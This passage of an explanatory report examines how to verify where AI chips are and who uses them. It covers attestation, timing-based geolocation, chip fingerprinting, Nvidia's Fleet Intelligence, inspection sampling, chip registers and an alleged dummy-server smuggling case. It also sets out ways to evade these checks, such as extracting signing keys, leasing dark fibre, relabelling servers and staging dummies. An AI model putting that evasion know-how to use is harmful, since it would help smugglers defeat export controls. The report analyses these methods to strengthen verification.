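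TEE.fail breaks one of the proof's assumptions, because an attacker with a stolen key can forge a processor's signature. A verifier using DCEA should therefore also look up the processor's number in the provider's registry, if the provider has one.

The researchers built a prototype on Google's cloud. A combined check took about 0.6 seconds, based on average times of 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM, 0.05 for the TDX quote and 0.2 for the comparison. A hardware TPM took 0.55 seconds, and TDX quotes on the researchers' own server took 1.1. These times are short enough for occasional checks. Availability is a bigger obstacle, because only one of the five providers they surveyed, Google, fully supported both versions of DCEA. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers that the comparison needs.

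In the simpler version of DCEA, the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and the software beneath the virtual machine, so its certificate is only as trustworthy as the company. Rezabek and colleagues consider this acceptable because a cloud company caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more business than it could gain. That seems right for a provider with millions of customers, but less so for a small neocloud that gets most of its income from one customer.

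The certificate for a virtual TPM often includes the cloud region as well. Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem, though a verifier enforcing an export rule would want the region. They suggest that the virtual machine do the comparison itself and release only a yes or no.

### Who could vouch for the Johor servers

The Johor firm owns its servers, so no cloud company can certify them. If the firm rents space in someone else's building, the landlord controls the doors and might be able to certify the servers, but it would have to supervise every visit by the firm's engineers. They normally enter to repair the machines, and an engineer alone with a server for 15 minutes might be able to take its attestation key. The verifier would also have to establish that the landlord was independent of the firm.

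An inspector could instead start each server with software they had brought and record the identity numbers of its processors and AI chips. The verifier could compare later attestations with this list. A match would show that the attestation came from a processor on the list, or from someone who had extracted its key. But it wouldn't show that the server was still in Johor. The firm could ship the server abroad the week after the inspection, and the server's signatures would still be valid.

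## Locating and counting chips from a distance

If the Johor firm moves a server abroad, the server's replies to a computer near Johor take longer to arrive. A verifier can use the reply time to calculate the server's maximum possible distance from that computer. O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which chips answer challenges from landmark servers, whose positions the verifier knows.

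### From a reply time to a distance

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a nonce to a chip, and the signed answer comes back after a time *T*, the round-trip time. The chip spends at least *p* of that time computing the answer. That leaves *T* − *p* for the signal to travel to the chip and back, at a speed of at most *v*. The distance *d* is therefore limited by

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in empty space and about 200 km in glass fibre. The signal has to make a round trip, so if the answer arrives within 2 ms, the responder is within 300 km of Singapore, or within 200 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. These limits assume that computing the answer took no time. A reply from Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 ms through empty space and 26 ms through fibre.

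The fibre limit is the usual one. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses it to test where machines that scan the internet claim to be, and cites earlier measurements in which all but 0.04 per cent of internet paths were slower than this limit, at under four-ninths of the speed of light. At that speed, a 2 ms reply would put the responder within 133 km. But those measurements covered ordinary paths. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a dishonest firm could lease dark fibre, which is spare cable, for its own use to shorten its reply times and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A radio link is faster than ordinary fibre. The 300 km limit is the safest for a verifier who expects cheating, because it holds for any kind of link.

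A claimant can add delay by making the chip wait or by sending its traffic on a detour, and network congestion can add more, but nobody can remove the time the signal needs to travel the distance. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the responder is near, but a slow one is poor evidence that it is far away. If a regulator investigates only chips that appear to be in China, a smuggler can avoid investigation by replying slowly to every landmark. Requiring owners to show that their chips are near an approved site prevents this, because a slow reply fails the test.

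The verifier must also avoid overestimating the computing time *p*. If it allows 20 ms for a signature that the chip can make in 2 ms, a dishonest firm has 18 ms to spare, enough for light to reach Shenzhen and return. Subtracting nothing is safest, but a slow signature then makes the limit too loose to be useful. A cryptographic technique called distance bounding avoids this problem. The chip first sends a fingerprint of a secret random string. The verifier then sends a string of its own, and the chip immediately returns the two combined. The verifier times only this short exchange, because the chip signs a record of it afterwards.

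### How accurate the timing is

A circle of 200 km around Singapore also includes southern Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. That is precise enough for a rule about chips reaching China, but not for Malaysia's export permits, because the test wouldn't detect a lorry taking chips across the bridge from Johor to Singapore.

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. If two circles don't overlap, either the measurements are wrong or different machines sent the two replies. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* discards machines whose circles are more than 50 km apart. It also allows a margin of 50 to 300 km before ruling out a claimed location, because the landmarks' positions are uncertain.

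Other methods try to narrow the area by converting each reply time into a likely distance instead of a maximum. This conversion is rough. *GeoFINDR* (2025) reports that a round trip of about 20 ms corresponded to true distances from 250 to 1,100 km, even between similar machines. The maximum distance for 20 ms, set by the speed of light in fibre, is 2,000 km. The measurements came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of devices for testing internet connections. A claimant can also shift its estimated position by delaying its replies to selected landmarks, whereas the same delays only enlarge the circles when the method uses maximum distances.

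*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts the typical precision of locating chips by response time at the level of a country, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it relatively low. A landmark close to the chip makes the estimate much more precise. If a reply arrives within 0.1 ms, the responder must be within 15 km, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But someone has to guard the landmark, because an attacker who takes it over can falsify its measurements, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A landmark in the Johor firm's own server hall would give the tightest limit, but it would also be the easiest for the firm to tamper with.

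The system would be cheap for a chip maker. Avellar and Grunewald quote estimates of under US$1 million to develop the chips' firmware and US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. The system can't track chips in a lorry or a warehouse, because they have to be switched on and connected to respond. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips but leaves the choice of method open.

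### Locating the chip and not just its key

A timed reply sets an upper limit on the distance to the device that holds the signing key. If the key is still in a chip that has gone to Shenzhen, a challenge relayed from Johor takes too long to answer. But if the firm extracts the key first, a small computer in Johor can use it to answer every challenge on time. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and suggest that ion beams or laser microscopes could read out a key. Such an attack might be worthwhile for a firm smuggling a few hundred chips.

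Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by small differences left by its manufacture, which are much harder to copy than a key. Their test makes different parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies between chips, and the list of results serves as a fingerprint. A seed chosen by the verifier sets which parts are used and how long each one waits, so a fingerprint from one seed doesn't work for another. The manufacturer runs the test with many seeds before selling the chip and stores the fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds, compares the chip's fingerprint with the stored ones and checks the reply time.

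Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. If the single-run error rate stayed the same for the Johor firm's 1,024 chips, about 12 would fail to match. The rate would probably be higher, since each chip could be confused with many more others. They haven't tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or a change of temperature.

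Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation is 29 ms, longer than a round trip to Shenzhen in fibre. A firm could hide the whole distance by speeding up the calculation that much, for instance by running the chip above its normal speed. The fingerprint can help to show which chip answered, but it can't also locate the chip unless the test becomes far shorter or steadier.

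### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia (2026) made generally available in May 2026, is a free monitoring service for owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre chips. The customer installs a monitoring program on each server. The program collects data on the server, its AI chips and their network connections, including temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can't use the service to switch chips off.

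The agent can also request attestations from the chips, daily or whenever the customer asks, and send them to another Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. This works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without attestation. The H100 does have a signing key, so this is a limit of the service, not the chip. For the Johor firm's 1,024 H100s, Nvidia would receive unattested data from agents running on servers that the firm administers.

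The customer also supplies the location shown on the dashboard, at least in the version that Nvidia documents. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers can group their machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries, and new machines have no zone until the customer assigns one. The customer can also enter a zone when enrolling a machine, and can change or delete it later, according to *Usage*, Nvidia's manual for the agent.

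Nvidia may eventually offer a better method. Avellar and Grunewald report that it is developing a location check based on reply times between a chip and Nvidia's own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The user guide and the manual don't describe such a check.

The customer's staff can see the locations on the dashboard, which runs on Nvidia's cloud, but reports differ on whether Nvidia can see them too. Jacobs says Nvidia can see when its chips appear in places where they aren't allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period. The customer can also stop the agent or remove its enrolment, after which the agent sends nothing.

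Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to prevent much smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since made declining harder. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check chips in person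 at customers' sites.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri*, on the Italian investment site Trading Center, notes that Nvidia didn't give the total number of chips subject to the requirement, so outsiders can't calculate the share covered.

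The announcement also included neither a start date nor an explanation of how an audit would establish a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The threat of losing future supplies should persuade a neocloud that wants more chips, but it matters less to one that has already sold its chips to a smuggler and plans to close. Until Nvidia explains how it measures location, an auditor should treat a zone on the dashboard as the operator's claim and ask for timed replies to support it.

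### Counting chips by the work they do

Fleet Intelligence counts the machines on which its agent is running. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator's software could instead set more work than a smaller number of chips could finish in time. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four kinds of work that could serve as challenges. They wanted to measure how busy a single chip was without trusting the chip or its server, but a verifier could use the same challenges to count chips.

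| Challenge | What the chip has to do | How the verifier checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle (proof of work) | Try different inputs until one has a hash below a target | Computes the hash of that input |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two large random matrices | Tests the product with random vectors |
| Sequential delay | Square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number | Checks a short proof sent with the result |
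| Memory residency | Compute a hash that depends on data scattered across a large part of its memory | Checks the hash and the reply time |

Matrix multiplication suits AI chips because they have special circuits for it, called tensor cores. The verifier sends random values from which the chip constructs two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and the chip computes their product *C*. Repeating the multiplication would take the verifier about 2*n*³ operations. A shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm avoids this. The verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and checks that

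*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

with a small tolerance for rounding. This takes about 6*n*² operations. A wrong product passes one such check with a probability of at most 1/2, and *k* checks with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Monfared and colleagues used *n* = 32,768 and *k* = 5. A wrong product would then get through at most once in 32 attempts, and the checking takes about 2,200 times less work than the multiplication.

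In the sequential challenge, each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand chips can't finish a single chain sooner than one chip can. The time to finish a chain is steady and grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. The time to solve a hash puzzle is much less predictable, because the chip may find a solution on its first try or its millionth. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a verifier would need about 100 puzzles to measure a chip's speed to within 10 per cent.

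For continuous monitoring, Monfared and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The verifier creates one or more challenges with fresh random values, starts a clock and sends them all together.
2. The chip solves them and returns one hash of all the answers.
3. The verifier checks the hash and records the time taken, minus an allowance for the network.
4. It repeats this at regular intervals and averages the times of the valid rounds.
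5. It accepts the chip if the average is no more than 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second.

The published procedure leaves rounds with a wrong or missing answer out of the average, so a chip that was busy most of the time could pass by answering only when it was free. A verifier should treat a missing answer as a failed round.

In tests on Nvidia's T4, a small older chip, and on the H100, the answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model, and larger models generally slowed them more. The clearest result came from the memory test, in which Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. When they moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the answers took over 350 ms longer. Running a model with 72 billion parameters had a similar effect, because the model and the data didn't both fit on the chip.

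They haven't set pass marks or measured error rates, so nobody yet knows how often an honest chip would fail. If the verifier runs the first three challenges continuously, they also use a lot of power and slow the chip's other work. The memory test uses little power but leaves much less memory for a customer's model.

### Why all the chips must answer at once

None of these challenges identifies an individual chip. Monfared and colleagues can use small differences in rounding to tell one model of chip from another, but any H100 can respond to a challenge meant for another H100. They accept this limitation because they were measuring activity, though it is a serious problem for counting chips.

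Suppose the Johor firm claims 1,024 H100s but has only 512. If the verifier tests the chips one after another, the firm can use its 512 chips to answer under their own serial numbers in the morning and under the missing chips' serial numbers in the afternoon. Every answer will be correct, and the verifier will count each chip twice.

The verifier can prevent this by sending all *N* challenges at the same moment with a deadline. If an H100 needs *w* seconds for one challenge and the deadline is *D* seconds, each chip can finish at most ⌊*D*/*w*⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of chips *m* must then satisfy

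*m* ≥ *N* / ⌊*D*/*w*⌋

If an honest chip needs *w* = 10 to answer a challenge and the deadline is *D* = 15, each chip has time for only one challenge, so 1,024 correct answers need 1,024 H100s. With *D* = 30, each chip has time for three, and 342 would be enough. The deadline must therefore be less than twice the time an honest chip needs. Matrix multiplication and sequential delay are suitable challenges because they take a steady amount of time, but a single hash puzzle is unsuitable because its solving time varies. A firm could also use fewer chips of a faster model, so this test measures total computing power more reliably than the number of chips.

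The memory challenge is a second way to catch double counting. If the verifier assigns a different 60 gigabytes of random data to each serial number, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only one set. To answer for two chips, it would have to fetch the second set from somewhere slower. But the verifier would have to send the firm 61 terabytes of data and keep a copy to check the answers.

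The same chips can also be counted twice. If one verifier tests the Johor cluster on Monday and another tests a related firm's cluster in Batam on Tuesday, one set of chips could answer both tests over the network. To prevent this, the verifiers would need to test both clusters at the same time. A firm could also rent the missing 512 chips for the hour of a scheduled test. Unannounced tests make this expensive, because the firm would have to keep the rented chips ready all the time.

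Signatures help because a verifier can require each answer to be signed with a different chip's key. A firm that had extracted the keys of 512 chips before selling them could supply all 1,024 signatures, but its remaining chips still couldn't do the work in time. Finishing the work on time doesn't show where the chips are, though. A chip in Shenzhen needs only about 26 ms more to deliver its answer, which is easily within a 15-second deadline. The firm could therefore keep the keys in Johor to answer the timed challenges and have the chips in Shenzhen do the work.

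### Fake chips at io.net

In 2024, people registered large numbers of nonexistent AI chips with io.net, a company that pools chips from many independent owners, rents them out and pays the owners partly in a cryptocurrency. This began before the currency launched, when owners earned rewards for keeping chips connected. The company relied largely on what each machine's own software reported, so people could register an ordinary computer as a server full of expensive hardware.

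In April 2024, io.net introduced a proof-of-work test that machines had to pass to stay on its list. Attackers responded by exploiting a flaw in its systems to change the descriptions of other owners' chips. Active connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. io.net also lost contact with genuine machines whose owners hadn't yet installed the update, so the drop doesn't measure how many machines were fake.

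Io.net's test dealt with nonexistent chips, which are easier to detect than real chips counted twice. A computer without an AI chip solves the right kind of puzzle far too slowly to pass, but a single real H100 can pass any number of tests if they come one at a time.

### Who uses the chips

Suppose all 1,024 of the Johor firm's chips reply to Singapore within 2 ms, fingerprints confirm which chips they are, and they all finish their matrix multiplications before the deadline. The firm has passed every check, but a customer in Shenzhen can still log in and use the whole cluster. The timed messages travel only between Singapore and Johor, so the customer's location doesn't affect the reply time.

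Avellar and Grunewald separate where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for, and give each category its own checks. When Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in November 2026, he said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and, as Tom's Hardware quotes him, "counted every one" of the chips. Even a correct count can't show whether Chinese companies were using them.

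## Inspections and chip registers

Timed replies can locate only chips that are running and connected. Someone has to visit servers in a crate or a warehouse to check them. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. It makes a few of these checks before a shipment, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and most of them afterwards, to find out whether the goods have arrived and the buyer is using them as promised.

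### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes five steps:

1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and proposes which ones to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the person making the visit arranges it with the US embassy.
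3. An export control officer, a special agent or a visiting team goes to the place where the goods should be and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to a watch list. The specialist also opens an investigative lead or nominates the company for the Unverified List, depending on the rating.

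A check can be rated favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were rated favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning the officer found signs of a violation. The other 94 were unverified, for example because the company wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find it. A US officer can't force open a warehouse in Malaysia, so BIS depends on consent and on the company's wish to keep buying American goods. The advance notice in step 2 is probably one of the conditions for getting in, but it gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

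At the Johor firm, a thorough officer would compare the serial numbers on the seller's invoice and delivery papers with those on the machines' labels and those stored in the chips, which the officer can read by switching on a server and querying them. Someone could easily print new labels to match the paperwork.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of all the checks. According to an earlier Senate report, cited by Tom's Hardware, there were only 11 such officers worldwide. If there were still 11 in fiscal year 2025, they made an average of nearly 150 checks each. BIS says it greatly expanded its enforcement staff in 2026.

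Inspectors never visit the recipients of most shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 with almost 1.8 million exports, which is about one check per 10,000 exports. Those exports include goods of every kind, so a buyer of restricted AI chips may be much more likely to get a visit.

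An approved check doesn't always take place either. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and the auditors found 99 of them still open in its computer system. Nobody had carried out 23 of these. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but the specialists hadn't closed them on time, and in 13 cases they had failed to add a company with a bad result to the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors and have agreed to monitor checks from approval to closure.

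### How many chips to check

Suppose a data centre's papers list 10,000 chips, and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are missing. An inspector picks *n* chips at random from the list and asks to see each one. If *f* is the share of chips missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The result would be almost the same for 100,000 chips, because the number of checks needed depends mainly on the share missing.

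Smaller shortfalls take many more checks to detect. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same confidence. The inspector has to check 9,500 chips out of 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that a single one is missing. A clean result from 59 checks therefore does not rule out several hundred missing chips. At the price in Speedmatrix's largest listed order, 500 H100s would cost about US$15 million.

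Inspectors also have to check a larger share of the servers in a small cluster. If six of the Johor firm's 128 servers are missing, an inspector must look for 50 of the 128 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

Opening eight servers with eight chips each is a quick way to check 64 chips, but it is less likely to reveal a theft than checking 59 chips picked individually at random, because a smuggler will usually take whole servers. If 5 per cent of the servers are missing, checking eight at random reveals a gap only 34 per cent of the time. The inspector should draw the serial numbers at random on the spot, since a firm that chooses which racks to show will choose full ones.

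BIS doesn't check shipments at random, and it has good reason to concentrate on suspicious ones. But most of the specialists the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed didn't know about or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One searched for transactions up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. So a low rate of violations in the resulting checks can't be used to estimate how many violations there are overall.

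The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip. If the firm has put a dummy in its place, and the inspector recognises a dummy with probability *q*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

An inspector who recognises one in ten of the dummies they check has a 26 per cent chance of finding a problem in 59 checks. An inspector who only counts boxes recognises none (*q* = 0), so their chance of finding a problem, *P*, is also zero, even if they count all 10,000 boxes.

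### The dummy-server prosecution

US prosecutors say this happened in 2025. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American company that made the servers; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company, Supermicro, is not a defendant and says the defendants deceived it.

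According to the indictment, the buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. It allegedly bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes, and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least US$510 million allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of dummies, non-working physical copies of the servers, where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's own compliance staff audited one rented warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras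 recorded the work. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it succeeded.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

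The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw had pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) reported in June that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

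If the allegations are right, a simple test would have exposed the dummies. An inspector could have picked 59 servers at random, had someone plug them in, and sent each chip a fresh nonce to sign, which a dummy can't do. The same test exposes a relabelled older server, because the serial number the chip reports won't match the sticker. The test is slow when servers are crated, and an inspector without the time or electricity for it should rate the check as unverified. The buyer should also have to explain why it has left hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing computers in boxes.

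A firm with advance notice of an inspection could borrow real servers for the day, so the inspector needs to compare the chips' own serial numbers with the delivery papers. The auditors' independence matters as much as their technique, because the seller's auditors are a weak check if a senior manager at the seller can choose them.

### A register of chips

A chip register would record where each chip ought to be between inspections. For one of the Johor firm's H100s, the entry might look like this:

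| Field | Entry | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The chip's serial number and the public key that matches its built-in signing key | Nvidia |
| Owner | The Johor firm, with its company number | The seller; any bank that has lent against the chip |
| Site | The building, hall and rack | The landlord; an inspector; timed replies |
| Transfers | The date of every sale or move, with the names of both parties | The other party to each transfer |

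An inspector can check the register against the hall by sampling, as accountants do with warehouse stock. The inspector picks chips from the register and looks for them in the hall to find missing ones, and also picks chips in the hall and looks them up to find ones that nobody has declared or that belong to someone else.

A chip register also makes double counting harder. If the Johor firm lends 200 chips to a related company in Batam for an inspection there, the inspector will see from the serial numbers that they are registered in Johor. And if police seize a smuggled server in Shenzhen, they can trace its chips to the last registered owner, which then has to explain how it lost them. That risk may deter a firm that wants to stay in business.

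An honest buyer should report a purchase to the register quickly, since it will want to show at its own inspections that it holds the chips lawfully. A smuggler has no such reason to report one. The register would still list the smuggled chips in Johor until someone looked for them, so it can't replace inspections or timed replies.

The register would never include some chips, such as those smuggled before it began and those from makers that don't take part. Epoch AI's estimates give an idea of how many there might be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming owners, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown parties.

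The registered owner may also be a front. Company-1 would have appeared in the register as the buyer of US$2.5 billion worth of servers, and every entry would have matched the invoices. A register that requires the beneficial owner's name is better, but somebody still has to check that name. Rentals may also go unreported. If a customer in Shenzhen rents all 1,024 of the Johor firm's chips, the chips' owner and site stay the same, so the firm has no transfer to report.

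No bill or company programme described so far would create the full register. After the House committee's vote in March 2026, the US Chip Security Act still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and normally to be signed by the president, to become law. Its location check would help confirm the site column but wouldn't identify an owner. Malaysia's planned data-centre law would record only totals, which stay the same when a firm replaces a real server with a dummy. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence comes closer to tracking individual chips, but customers enter the locations themselves.

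### Agreements between states

Researchers have proposed similar registers for international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Under such an agreement, each state would have to satisfy the others that nobody on its territory was using a large group of chips for a forbidden purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals. Five of them show the main differences:

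- *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), which is about methods of verification and sets no limit of its own on computing power.
- *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford, which is also about methods.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues (2025), which proposes an agreement with specific limits.
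- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), which would license developers.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), which is subtitled *Building the Pause Button*.

| Proposal | Register of chip locations | Tracking from the factory | Chips moved into monitored sites | KYC by compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
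| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Seven of the eight proposals include a location register, and seven include on-site inspectors. Six, including those by Baker, Harack and Scher and their colleagues, also include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site it suspects. Such a visit would leave less time to stage the site than an end-use check BIS has announced in advance.

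Ownership gets much less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten have no separate category for establishing who owns a chip, and the nearest measure, KYC by compute providers, appears in only two of the eight proposals. This makes some sense for an agreement between states, because each government would answer for every chip on its territory, whoever owned it. It is poorly suited to an export rule that depends on whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.

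Only Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips, moving them into a limited number of monitored facilities. Their monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Consolidation makes counting much easier, because inspectors can stay at each site permanently. It also gives the parties a last resort if they can't tell what the chips are doing, which is to cut the power to a whole facility at once. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this arrangement technically sufficient for declared chips, but they don't assess legal, commercial or political objections, which could easily be decisive. The Johor firm would have to give up its own hall, and a state would have to gather its most valuable computers where its rivals could watch them.

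### Clusters that nobody has declared

Inspectors can check a declared site by sampling because they have a list of what should be there. Undeclared clusters are not on any list, so inspectors have to start by searching buildings. If one of 10,000 buildings contained a hidden cluster and all of them looked alike, inspectors would have to enter 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Large clusters can be recognised by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which stand out beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

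A cluster of 1,000 H100s, about the size of the Johor firm's, draws about 1 MW and can use the same type of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units and use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is actively hiding its chips, they think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected.

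Sales records are more useful for identifying who owns AI chips than for locating them. Epoch AI traced about 78 per cent of advanced AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it identified contained only 15 per cent of them. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

The best way to reduce the problem is to register new chips at the factory and track them from there, which leaves only older chips to find. This is feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Whistleblowers could help find the older chips, since even a small hidden cluster needs people to install and run it, though fewer than a large one.

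Inspectors at a declared site can also measure its electricity use and the traffic between its servers. The Johor firm's 1,024 chips should draw about 1 MW when busy, while dummy chips would draw nothing. Patterns in power and traffic may also help distinguish training a large model from answering customers' questions. But the chips use the same electricity whether the firm is training a model for itself or for a customer in Shenzhen.

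## Finding out which model answers and who runs it

The Johor firm says that a particular model answers at api.example.com. Even if it has proved that it controls the address and has 1,024 chips in Johor, it could be buying the answers from another company and passing them on.

### From the user to the provider

A request can go through several companies before it reaches a model. For example, a user in Jakarta might buy access from a reseller. The reseller sends the user's requests to a router, a service that offers many companies' models through one address. The router sends them through a proxy, a server that forwards traffic under its own address, and the proxy delivers them to the provider, the company that runs the model.

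*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the router's part in this:

1. The customer's program sends a request with a key that the router has issued.
2. The router checks the key and chooses one of its own accounts with a provider.
3. It attaches that account's key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the answer and records how many tokens the customer used. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.

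TLS encrypts each connection separately, so the router can read and change both the prompt and the answer. The provider sees only the router's account.

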